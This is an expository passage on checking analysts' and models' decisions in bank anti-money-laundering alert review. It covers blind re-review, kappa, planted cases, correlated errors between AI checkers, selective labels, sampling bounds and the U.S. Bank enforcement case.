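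Limiting auditors to objective standards would protect banks from auditors who prefer a different alert threshold. It could also discourage an auditor from concluding that an analyst closed a case wrongly, because that is also a judgement. A bank can avoid this problem by writing down in advance what requires escalation. An auditor who then found, for example, that 8% of sampled closures broke those criteria would be applying an objective standard. If the criteria are lax, though, the auditor has less basis for objecting.

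### A re-review, step by step

The bank first draws a sample according to risk and outcome. Most closed alerts are low-risk, so it oversamples the high-risk groups and then corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose analysts closed 9,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk alerts in a quarter, and re-reviewers examine 200 of each. They find 2 wrong closures in the low-risk sample (1%) and 16 in the high-risk sample (8%). Applied to the full groups, these rates imply about 90 + 80 = 170 wrong closures among 10,000, or 1.7%. Pooling the two samples without the correction would give 18 in 400, or 4.5%, which is too high.

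The sample should include escalated alerts as well as closed ones, both to measure how often analysts escalate needlessly and to keep the check blind. If re-reviewers know that every alert in the sample was closed, they know the first analyst's decision even if the screen hides it.

Next, the bank hides the first analyst's decision, the model's score and anything that would reveal either, such as the analyst's narrative or a later note that the bank ended the relationship. The best evidence on hiding the first decision comes from breast cancer screening, where two readers usually examine each mammogram. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.1 million screenings in England. In about a third of them, the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

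Seeing the first reader's decision seems to have influenced second readers only when that decision was to recall a woman for more tests. Among women attending their first screening whom the first reader had recalled, second readers also recalled 74.7% when they could see the decision and 69.8% when they could not. When the first reader had not recalled a woman, second readers recalled about 2.3% whether or not they could see the decision.

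Blind reading did not clearly increase the number of cancers found. The centres that used it also differed in other ways, since even their first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, recalled fewer women. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger benefit: the screening programme detected 83% of cancers with blind reading and 76% without it, but blind reading also led to more biopsies on healthy women. That programme had no third reader to settle disagreements. The evidence that blind re-review would uncover more wrongly closed alerts is therefore mixed. A bank still needs blind re-review to learn how often two people independently reach the same answer. British screening software lets second readers unblind themselves, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, so a bank should at least log whether a re-reviewer opened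 the hidden fields.

The re-reviewer then decides the case afresh from the original transactions, using only what the first analyst could have known at the time. News that appeared three months later may be a reason to reopen the case, but it doesn't show that closing it was a mistake. The re-reviewer also needs to be able to investigate fully. The Dutch Banking Association warns that banks often put sampled cases through a shortened process, for example without contacting the customer, so the outcomes aren't comparable with those of a full investigation. The re-reviewer should record a decision and only then read the first analyst's notes, which may contain a good reason that the transactions alone don't show.

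When the first two reviewers disagree on a case, a third person decides it, ideally after seeing both sets of reasons but no names. The third person should also receive some cases on which the first two agreed, without being told which ones, because both may have made the same error.

Finally, the bank records what kind of error it found, because the remedies differ. If the analyst never saw the decisive payment, the screen may need changing. If the analyst saw it but did not recognise the pattern, training may help. If the analyst correctly followed a bad procedure, as many of Michigan's benefit examiners did, more training will only spread the error. A cluster of wrong closures just above the triage model's cut-off is a reason to distrust the score in that range. If the re-reviewer finds grounds for suspicion, the bank has to reopen the case, because it still has a duty to report despite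 the first analyst's mistake.

Reviewing every case twice takes a lot of work. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 mammograms, in which the first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. That is 13% more cancers, but each additional one took about 1,200 second readings to find, and 530 women without cancer had further tests. Banks therefore have good reason to review every alert twice only where a mistake would do the most harm, and to re-review a sample of the rest.

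### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same 1,000 alerts.

| | B escalates | B closes |
|---|---|---|
| A escalates | 20 | 30 |
| A closes | 30 | 920 |

They agree on 940 alerts, or 94%, which sounds excellent. But each escalates only 5% of alerts. As in the earlier example of an analyst who closed 95 alerts in 100 unread, random choices at that rate would produce agreement of 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

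κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low here because both reviewers escalated only 20 of the 80 alerts that at least one of them escalated.

The English mammograms show the same effect in real data. Readers disagreed on 3.57% of women with blind reading and 3.37% without it, a difference a manager would hardly notice. Among women whom the first reader had recalled, they disagreed on 38.6% with blind reading and 33.0% without it. The published rates imply a kappa of about 0.62 with blind reading and 0.66 without it. The higher kappa probably includes some copying, which kappa cannot distinguish from independent agreement.

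Kappa also depends on how common escalation is. If the two reviewers had agreed to escalate 470 alerts and close 470, and still disagreed on 60, agreement would remain 94% but kappa would be 0.88. A bank should therefore publish the four counts with kappa, and should not use kappa alone to compare teams that handle very different alerts.

Kappa also doesn't show which reviewer was right. Suppose the third person examines the 60 disagreements and finds that 24 deserved escalation, 12 escalated only by A and 12 only by B. Suppose also that the 20 joint escalations were all correct. Each reviewer then found 32 true cases. B caught 20 of A's 32, and A caught 20 of B's 32, which suggests that each catches about 62.5% of true cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.375 × 0.375, or about 14%, of all true cases. That would be about seven of the 920 alerts that both reviewers closed.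 The real number is probably higher, because a case that is hard for one reviewer tends to be hard for the other.

### Planted cases

The bank can measure directly how often reviewers miss planted cases because the correct answers are known, whereas re-review depends on a second opinion that may also be wrong.

For years, airports have tested security officers with software that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. At the European airport studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues), the target was to add such an image to 2.9% of bags. Officers learned at once whether an item they had flagged was a projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers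 in the European Union whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers over four years. Officers who did better on projected threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted cases measure the ability to detect real ones, although an earlier study found this link in one dataset but not in another.

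About 100 planted images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers and the rest from chance. That is enough for a first indication, but for decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By the standard formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per officer, and 0.9 about 390.

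A bank analyst who spends half an hour on each alert reads perhaps 3,500 a year. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, that analyst would take a year to see 100 planted cases and almost four years to see 390. The numbers needed may differ for banks, because alerts are not X-ray images. But a bank should expect to learn about a team's weaknesses from planted cases long before it can use them to rank the team's members fairly.

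Planted cases also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 projected images, and 34% showed visible artefacts or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags. An invented company with no website and no transactions before March would be just as easy to spot. Real past cases with changed names and dates are more convincing, though an analyst who searches the web for the new name will find nothing. The bank also has to plant harmless cases, because an analyst who escalates everything would catch every planted criminal. And it has to intercept planted cases before anyone reports a fictitious customer to the authorities.

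In financial crime, vendors offer similar tests for software. AML Analytics sells synthetic transactions that imitate known laundering patterns and says it uses them to help regulators test firms' monitoring systems. Such a test shows whether the system raises an alert, but not whether an analyst would recognise the crime from the alert. Some banks may also plant cases in analysts' queues. Unless they publish the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the scores predict performance on real alerts, as test scores did at the airport.

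### AI as the second checker

An AI system can re-read every alert, which no team of human reviewers could manage. It helps only if it is right in cases where the first decision was wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. Applied to alerts, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of suspicious cases that each checker wrongly closes, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both close is

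p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the first checker misses 10% of suspicious cases and the second misses 5%. Among 1,000 suspicious cases, the first checker misses 100.

| Correlation between errors | Missed by both | First checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95 of 100 |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 75 of 100 |
| The highest possible (0.69) | 50 | 50 of 100 |

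The two checkers' accuracy is the same in every row, but the number of criminals who get past both varies tenfold. If a vendor reports only each model's accuracy, the bank still needs to know how often both miss the same criminal.

Studies suggest that different language models' errors are normally substantially correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share the same base. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, much as kappa does, and still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Replacing the language model with another type of AI may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of AI grading against written criteria, language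 models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge.

Buying the second model from another developer may do little to solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false statements, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a different reading method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The second model's accuracy matters more than who developed it. None of these studies used financial cases, so a bank has to measure the overlap on its own alerts.

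A bank can measure how often two checkers make the same mistakes by running both on planted cases and on re-reviewed cases that a third person has settled, then counting the cases both got wrong. It should count wrong closures and wrong escalations separately, because the checkers may share one kind of error and not the other. If the first checker is an analyst and the second is an AI that learned from analysts' past dispositions, the AI is likely to repeat analysts' mistakes. An analyst who saw the first model's score may also have followed it. The bank could then have matching assessments on file from the first model, the analyst and the second AI that all depend on the first model's score.

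Gorbett and colleagues also describe a partial test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The bank gives each model two opposite statements on separate occasions, such as "the invoices account for these payments" and "the invoices do not account for these payments". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. In the paper's example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one, so the test detects 6 of the 10 shared errors. It misses the other 4, in which both models consistently gave the wrong answer, so it reveals less when models rarely contradict themselves.

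Giving a second checker different evidence may improve the check more than using a different model. A checker that uses the links between accounts, or a person who phones the importer's customers, can find facts that were never in the file.

### The record a closed alert should leave

All these checks depend on a record of what happened, but US law does not require one for many closures. On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four other agencies said in answers to frequently asked questions about SARs that a firm does not have to document a decision not to file (FinCEN, 2025). FinCEN had encouraged such records but never required them. For firms that keep them, a short statement will usually suffice, with more detail in complex cases. The agencies said the answers did not change the law.

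FinCEN and banking regulators issued new FAQs on suspicious activity reports in response to complaints about documentation. Lawyers at enforcement agencies had been known to second-guess decisions not to file that lacked exhaustive justification, so firms spent heavily on defensive paperwork, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* reports that, in a speech before the FAQs were published, a Treasury official acknowledged the industry's complaint of an "increasingly onerous level of documentation". The time spent on that documentation could go to cases that matter more.

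However, replacing full narratives with one-sentence reasons achieves most of the saving of writing nothing. If a narrative takes 15 minutes and a sentence takes one, the switch saves about 4,700 hours over 20,000 closed alerts. Dropping the sentence as well saves only another 330 hours.

Saving those last 330 hours would deprive the bank of a great deal of evidence. Without a reason on file, a re-reviewer who disagrees with a closure cannot tell whether the analyst missed the decisive payment or saw it and had a good explanation. An independent tester has less evidence to examine, and the bank, like Uber in the Amsterdam court, cannot show what its reviewers did. FinCEN's answer makes the short statement optional, but a bank that wants assurance of its analysts' decisions needs it.

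Software can record most of the rest without taking any of the analyst's time. A useful log includes what triggered the alert, the data on the screen, the model's version, score and recommendation, and when the analyst saw them. It also records who or what closed the alert and any earlier decision that the analyst changed. For an automatic closure, the log needs the threshold and the model's inputs so that someone can reproduce the result. The analyst only has to add the fact that settled the case, such as "sixty payments match sixty orders in the March sales ledger".

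### How wrong dispositions become training data

The Dutch Banking Association describes how banks use analysts' outcomes to monitor their models' performance and retrain them. Each outcome becomes a label, the answer the model learns to predict. A wrongly closed alert therefore trains the model to treat similar behaviour as harmless.

Errors do limited damage when they are spread evenly over all kinds of alert, because they lower every estimated probability by a similar proportion, but they do more damage when they are concentrated in one kind. Suppose 2,000 alerts concern small businesses with many individual payers, and 120 of them (6%) are truly suspicious. Analysts find this pattern hard to recognise and wrongly close 90 of the 120, so only 30 of the 2,000 alerts (1.5%) are labelled suspicious. If the bank automatically closes alerts that a model gives less than a 2% chance of being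 suspicious, and the model has learned these labels well, the bank will close the whole group, including all 120 suspicious cases.

Testing the model against the same labels would show only 30 missed cases. Once the model closes such alerts automatically, analysts no longer read them, so they produce no new labels that could correct it. If the bank then labels these closures as harmless, the next version will learn that the pattern is never suspicious.

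The association recommends that experienced analysts re-validate samples of alerts so that the feedback is reliable. For this to work, the corrected disposition has to replace the old label in the training data, not just appear in a quality report. The bank should also record whether each label came from a single analyst, a settled re-review or an automatic closure, and should never treat an automatic closure as proof that the alert was harmless. Settled re-reviews are too few to train a model on, but they are the best cases for testing it. They should include decisions that analysts made without seeing the model's score, because otherwise the model may be tested partly against labels that its own scores influenced.

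## Checking the alerts that no person reads

Re-reviews and planted cases test analysts' decisions. When a model closes an alert by itself, or when nothing raises an alert, the bank learns whether it missed something only if it has someone check. It can therefore measure precision directly but has to estimate recall.

### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of bail in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court finds out whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases them, so its records cannot show how the people it kept in jail would have behaved.

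*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether AI could improve on its loan officers. When the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. It had no repayment record for loans that officers had refused but the AI would have granted, because those loans were never made.

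A bank's alert files have the same gap. They can show what would have happened if a triage model had closed alerts that analysts investigated, but not how many criminals a new model would find among customers nobody looked at. Suppose a new model would raise 5,000 alerts. The old system also raised 3,000 of them, and analysts found 600 of those suspicious. Nobody investigated the other 2,000, so between 600 and 2,600 of the new model's alerts could be suspicious. As D'Amour explains, the width of this range depends on how often the new system would act where the old one did not. Further analysis of the same files cannot remove this uncertainty without extra assumptions.

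Leitão and colleagues point out that a bank never learns whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent. If the bank lets a fraud through, the victim will often complain, but nobody complains when it wrongly closes a laundering alert. A bank with good figures on missed fraud may therefore have none on missed laundering.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of case it contains too few of. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail here, even if the records contain everything relevant to the decision. If a bank closes every alert below a certain score, it has no investigated alerts below that score to give more weight to, so it has to investigate some low-scoring alerts.

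### What to sample, and how

Two groups of cases go unread. The first is activity that scored below the alert threshold and so raised no alert. The second is alerts that the rules raised and a triage model then closed. In the earlier worked example, the first group contained 979,120 customers, 100 of them suspicious, and the second contained 10,008 alerts, 18 of them true. If 300 cases were drawn at random from each group, the first sample would have about a 3% chance of including any of the suspicious customers, and the second would have a 42% chance of including any of the wrongly closed alerts.

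Random sampling is therefore a practical check on automatic closures, but a weak one on everything below the threshold. The Dutch Banking Association lets banks choose cases for below-the-line sampling, which means investigating cases below the threshold, either at random or by targeted criteria. Targeting customers who scored just under the threshold, for example, finds more missed cases per hour of work than random sampling and helps the bank decide whether to lower the threshold. But the results apply only to the targeted customers, so they cannot show how much the bank misses overall.

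Banks typically run targeted tests by lowering the existing threshold by a small amount, such as 10%. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, thinks this is unlikely to improve detection much. Its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024) suggests using below-the-line reviews to try out entirely different models instead. That is sensible, because a launderer whose methods the current model does not detect may score close to zero.

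The group also recommends looking at SARs that began outside the monitoring system, such as with a referral from branch staff. If 200 reports began this way and the system had flagged 120 of those customers, it caught 60% of the customers who were found without it. These customers are not a random sample, since a cashier notices odd cash deposits more easily than odd transfers. But the bank has already investigated them, so the comparison takes almost no extra work.

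The Dutch Banking Association also mentions score-curve extrapolation. The bank plots the share of alerts that prove suspicious at each score above the threshold, then extends the curve to scores below it. This assumes that the model ranks uninvestigated cases as accurately as investigated ones, which is part of what the bank needs to find out.

The association admits two weaknesses in sampling. Analysts are scarce, so samples tend to be small and the margins of error large. Banks also often investigate sampled cases less thoroughly than ordinary ones. A bank can reduce the second problem by putting sampled closures into the ordinary queue without marking them. Analysts then investigate them as usual, without knowing that a model has judged them harmless.

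Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, studied a European bank that was testing automatic closure, and their interviews suggest why the marking matters. When the bank showed investigators the model's priority rating instead of closing alerts automatically, one said the rating "influences me quite a bit". In the automatic version, the model scored alerts from some simpler rules and closed the lowest scorers, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. A dedicated team checked the closures.

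An investigator at that bank said the main risk was having to reinvestigate closed alerts when they became relevant to a later case. These reopened alerts help measure misses, because if the later investigation shows that one deserved escalation, the bank has found a miss without sampling for it. Reinvestigating an alert is harder when its record has little detail, and these records contain only the model's score in place of the reason an analyst would have written.

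### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a bank automatically closes 200,000 alerts in a year. Staff investigate 300 of them, chosen at random, and find no missed cases. Even if 0.5% of the closures (1,000 cases) were wrong, staff would have a 22% chance of finding none of them in a sample of that size.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, the miss rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. With n reviews and no missed case, the upper bound u satisfies

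(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 300 clean reviews, the bound is about 1%, so the bank may have missed up to 2,000 cases. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or 200 cases, the bank needs about 3,000 clean reviews. At half an hour each, they take 1,500 hours, compared with 100,000 hours to read every closed alert. If reviewers find one missed case among the 300, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

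The number of reviews matters far more than the percentage of closures they cover. If a bank checks 1% of 200,000 closures and all 2,000 are clean, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.15%. If it checks 1% of 2,000 closures, 20 clean reviews give an upper bound of 14%.

These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every true case. If they recognise only 60%, the sample gives an upper bound on the rate of misses they can recognise, and the bank has to divide that bound by 0.6 to cover all misses.

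| Random reviews, no missed case found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every true case | Upper bound if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% (2,000 cases) | 1.7% (3,300 cases) |
| 1,000 | 0.30% (600 cases) | 0.50% (1,000 cases) |
| 3,000 | 0.10% (200 cases) | 0.17% (330 cases) |

Lowering the bound to 0.1% with such reviewers takes about 5,000 reviews. A bank that has never tested its reviewers with planted cases doesn't know the detection rate to divide by.

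A low miss rate among closed alerts can also hide poor recall. Suppose the model closed 200,000 alerts and 99% of those closures were correct, so it wrongly closed 2,000 true cases. If analysts found 4,000 true cases among the alerts they read, the bank missed a third of the true cases among its alerts. If the model had wrongly closed only 200, the bank would have missed about 5%. A report on automatic closure should give both the percentage of closures that were correct and the percentage of true cases missed.

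Evidence also goes out of date. A bank that investigates 250 closures a month has 3,000 after a year, but if each result takes a month, the evidence is six and a half months old on average. If the miss rate could have risen by 0.01 percentage points a month, Deng's allowance for change raises the bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%. In one of Deng's stress tests, the true error rate was slightly above the permitted limit, and in the worst setting a rule with no allowance for change wrongly approved automation 99.96% of the time, compared with about 4% for a rule with the correct allowance.

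Stratified sampling, in which the bank divides the closures into groups and samples each at its own rate, reduces the number of reviews needed. Suppose 20,000 of the 200,000 closures scored just below the cut-off, and earlier checks suggest that 1% of these were wrong, compared with 0.02% of the other 180,000. The expected total is then 236 missed cases. A simple random sample of 3,000 closures would estimate this total with a standard error of about 125 cases. The most efficient stratified sample gives each group a share of the reviews proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p its expected miss rate. This sample would achieve the same standard error with about 1,310 reviews, 575 from just below the cut-off and 735 from the rest.

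This saving applies to the best estimate. A guaranteed upper limit is harder to get with few reviews. Even if all 735 reviews in the large group find no missed cases, that group could still contain about 730. The bank can get a lower limit if it has other evidence about part of the group. Suppose 140,000 of the closed alerts duplicate others, on the same transactions, that analysts have already investigated. The bank then needs to sample only the remaining 60,000, and about 900 reviews that find no missed cases are enough to show that no more than 200 of those closures were wrong.

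### U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran below-the-line tests for years and kept finding suspicious activity. Its parent company accepted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which accompanied a deferred prosecution agreement (a deal that suspends criminal charges on conditions). The monitoring software used rules and unusualness scores, but a bank could make the same mistakes with a machine-learning model.

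From 2004 the bank set part of the system to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, as the vendor had recommended. It reduced that number from an initial 1,500 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped the alerts from the six of its 22 rules that produced the most. Internal documents from as early as 2005 described the limits as increasingly based on staffing. For much of the period the bank had between 25 and 30 investigators. In June 2013, its report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

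Staff investigated samples of activity just outside the alert limits to see what the caps excluded. By October 2009 they had tested 47 items, and 17 had led to a SAR. The bank's anti-money-laundering officer reported the rate to the chief compliance officer as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported SAR rates averaging between 30% and 80% for the four queries tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the average over the same year as 50%.

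Although the sample had only 47 cases, the true rate of suspicious alerts just below the threshold was very probably above 20%, even allowing for chance. In the earlier routing example, a review was worth its cost when an alert had a 0.25% chance of being suspicious. A few dozen reviews can show that a threshold is badly wrong, but it takes thousands to show that almost no suspicious alerts fall below it.

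Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have the staff to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. According to the minutes, the reason was that most of the suspicious customers below the threshold would eventually rise above it and be caught. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers had done so, and it ignored the delay for those who had. The U.S. Department of Justice said the main reason was that the tests kept revealing suspicious activity that the bank lacked the resources to address.

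When a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the monthly limit of 500 alerts, staff replaced it with score thresholds chosen to produce about as many. Another rule suppressed any new query alert on an account that had set one off in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. FinCEN reports that a limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. A bank that excludes duplicates from its samples should therefore check that they concern the same transactions, not just the same customer.

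Nobody independent had examined the system either, although the bank's supervisor had recommended an independent examination. The employee who managed the software wrote the validation and asked a colleague to acknowledge having reviewed it. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything".

The bank later reanalysed six months of transactions without the caps and with other gaps closed, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late SARs covering transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late SARs to suppressed alerts. It fined the bank $185 million and, as KFGO reported, later acted against a former bank officer personally.

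About 9% of the extra alerts in the reanalysis led to a SAR, a far smaller share than in the tests just below the thresholds. The reanalysis also covered failings unrelated to the caps, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But one would expect a lower rate further below the thresholds, so a bank should not apply the result of a targeted sample to all the alerts it left unread.

A cap on alerts can be reasonable when a bank has too few investigators, since every bank has to choose which alerts to read first. U.S. Bank went wrong by letting its staffing determine what it would investigate after its own tests had shown that it was missing suspicious activity. A bank can guard against this by deciding before each test what result will make it lower the threshold or hire more people, and by sending the results to someone who does not manage the investigators' budget.

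### How many missed cases are acceptable

No sample can show that a bank misses nothing, so the bank needs a tolerance for missed cases. The bank could use the earlier routing rule to set it. If the rule allowed 0.25% of alerts just below the cut-off to be suspicious, but a sample of them shows that 1% were, the cut-off is too high.

A bank saves money on analysts' time by setting a looser limit on the share of automatic approvals that may be fraudulent. In Deng's tests on online payments, the system could automate 84.4% of decisions with a limit of 2%, but none with a limit of 0.1%. The person who sets the limit therefore largely decides how much analyst time the bank saves.

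At the European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, the model validation unit, a manager who owned the model, and a risk committee set the tolerance together. This is better than leaving it to the developers or to the team whose workload the model reduces. But the validation unit also had to judge whether the model stayed within the tolerance it had helped to set. It would be cleaner for the risk committee to set the tolerance, the validation unit to measure the model against it, and internal audit and the supervisor to see both the tolerance and the results.

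A bank that tolerates some missed cases must still report any suspicious case its sample turns up. A model can stay within an overall limit on missed cases while missing nearly every case of one particular crime, so the Dutch Banking Association wants banks to sort missed cases by type of risk.

### When a new model misses what the old one caught

The question of how many missed cases to tolerate is most pressing when a bank replaces its monitoring system. The new model may find more crime overall but still miss customers the bank would have reported under the old rules. Critics call the demand that it miss none of them "no SAR (suspicious activity report) left behind".

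The Wolfsberg Group argues that aiming for 100% recall of past reports is likely to produce an ineffective system. Banks filed many of those reports defensively, to avoid trouble with regulators, and a model that has to reproduce them will also reproduce many needless alerts. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025) accepts that a new approach may not detect everything the bank once considered suspicious. It describes running the old and new systems in parallel for a set period as a relic of less advanced testing. The Dutch Banking Association likewise asks for a net improvement and does not require a parallel run by default.

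Both bodies represent banks, which save money if supervisors agree. Still, they have a good argument because of selective labels. Suppose the old system led to 1,000 reports last year, and the new model, run on the same data, would have flagged 850 of those customers. The bank can see the 150 losses in its files but none of the gains, because nobody investigated the customers whom only the new model flags. A comparison based on old reports alone will therefore always make the new model look worse.

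The bank can correct this by sampling. If the new model flags 3,000 customers that the old system did not, staff can investigate 300 of them at random. If 45 of those 300 lead to a report, the model would find about 450 new cases while losing the 150. Whether that is an improvement depends on what kinds of cases the 150 were.

The Wolfsberg Group gives several reasons why losing an old report may not matter. The report may have been of low quality, another control may catch the same activity, or newer data may explain what once looked suspicious. The bank can check the last two, and the group says that a bank relying on other controls should confirm that they work before it switches systems. The first is harder to accept because the bank is judging the quality of reports it would rather not produce. Under the EU regulation that applies from July 2027, banks must report all suspicious transactions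 regardless of amount, so a small sum does not make a report unnecessary. A fairer test is to have experienced analysts review the lost cases without knowing which system flagged them, and count how many they would report today.

Past data cannot show what the new model will miss next year. Once the bank turns off the old rules, it no longer learns of new cases that only those rules would have caught. The Wolfsberg Group's objection to parallel runs is persuasive if analysts have to investigate two full sets of alerts. The bank can reduce that work by leaving the old rules running in the background for some months and investigating a random sample of the alerts that only they raise.

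## Auditing unusual cases where models fail

A bank can check thousands of automatic closures and still see almost none of the cases its model handles worst, because those cases are rare. An edge case is one that differs from most cases in the model's training and test data. The model's average performance is a poor guide to how it will handle edge cases, so auditors have to look for them or create them.

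### Kinds of edge case

| Kind | Example | Why a model may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rare crime | Trade-based laundering, which moves value through falsely priced or described goods | It has few past cases to learn from |
| New method | A scheme using a payment product launched last month | It has no past cases |
| Unfamiliar customer | The first charity at a bank for small shops | It has not learned what is normal for a charity |
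| Missing or late data | A transfer with no country code | It scores an incomplete record as if it were complete |
| Drift | Customers moving from cash to instant payments | The patterns it learned no longer hold |
| Evasion | Activity shaped to stay under an alert threshold | Each part looks ordinary |

Drift and evasion are easy to confuse because both make a model worse over time. *AMLgentex* (2025) lists them separately among seven difficulties of detecting laundering. Drift happens when customers change their habits for reasons unrelated to the bank's model, whereas evasion happens when criminals change their behavior to get past it. Retraining on recent data often corrects for drift, but corrects for evasion only if the bank caught some of the criminals who adapted.

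Evasive cases are probably underrepresented in a bank's records. In the *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) simulation, only 14.5% of criminal payments ever receive a confirmed label, and evasive schemes receive one about half as often as standard ones. At those rates, if evasive and standard payments were equally common, evasive ones would make up only about a third of confirmed cases. The rates at a real bank may differ, but it is plausible that evasive schemes are confirmed less often there too.

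Some cases look ordinary because one bank sees only part of them. In a cycle, money passes through several accounts and returns to where it started, and the transfer that closes the loop may take place at another bank. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) used synthetic data to test how much outside information helps a bank detect money laundering. Outside information improved cycle detection most when the network was most fragmented. It did not help with fan-out, in which one account pays many others, because the paying bank already holds the evidence.

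### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a bank tests its model on 1,000 known cases of laundering, 50 of them trade-based.

| | Cases | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common kinds | 950 | 940 | 98.9% |
| Trade-based | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The model meets a target of 95% recall, the figure the Dutch Banking Association uses as an example. But trade-based laundering accounts for 5% of the cases and 80% of the misses. If the model also missed the ten trade-based cases it still catches, overall recall would fall only to 94%. If a new version caught five more common cases and five fewer trade-based ones, overall recall would not change, although the model would miss nine in ten trade-based cases.

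Published results can hide the same problem. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes a method for finding networks of accounts that launder money in small amounts. On synthetic data, about 70% of the alerts from its better versions were correct, except for one pattern, labelled "existing mules". Readers can see this exception only because the paper breaks down its results by pattern.

A bank should set a minimum recall for each serious risk and report the number of cases behind each figure. Dividing the cases into more groups leaves fewer in each, which widens the margins of error. *KONTOGRAPH* had only 44 confirmed criminal payments in its test data, too few to distinguish models of similar quality even without dividing the payments by type of crime.

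If a model has poor recall for one risk, the bank can train a separate model for that risk, with its own features and alert threshold. The Dutch Banking Association calls these focus models. They are easier to correct than one general model, but because the bank trains each independently, they can miss combinations of risks.

### Coverage of each risk

A bank rarely has 50 known cases of a rare crime. The association therefore proposes three measures of how well a model covers each risk, two of which need no known cases.

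The first is the number and type of features (the facts the model uses) that relate to the risk. A model whose features include no information about goods, prices or shipping is unlikely to detect a false invoice. The bank should also check how strongly each feature influences the score, because ten features with almost no weight provide little coverage. But a feature that describes rare behaviour may affect few alerts and still be decisive in them.

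The second measure is the number of alerts per risk. An alert often has several causes, so the bank has to divide it among them. It can use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature is added, across every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a model gives an average customer a score of 0.10. Heavy cash deposits alone would raise the score to 0.50, transfers to high-risk countries alone would raise it to 0.20, and the two together would raise it to 0.90. Cash adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The transfers add 0.10 if they come first and 0.40 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to the total increase of 0.80.

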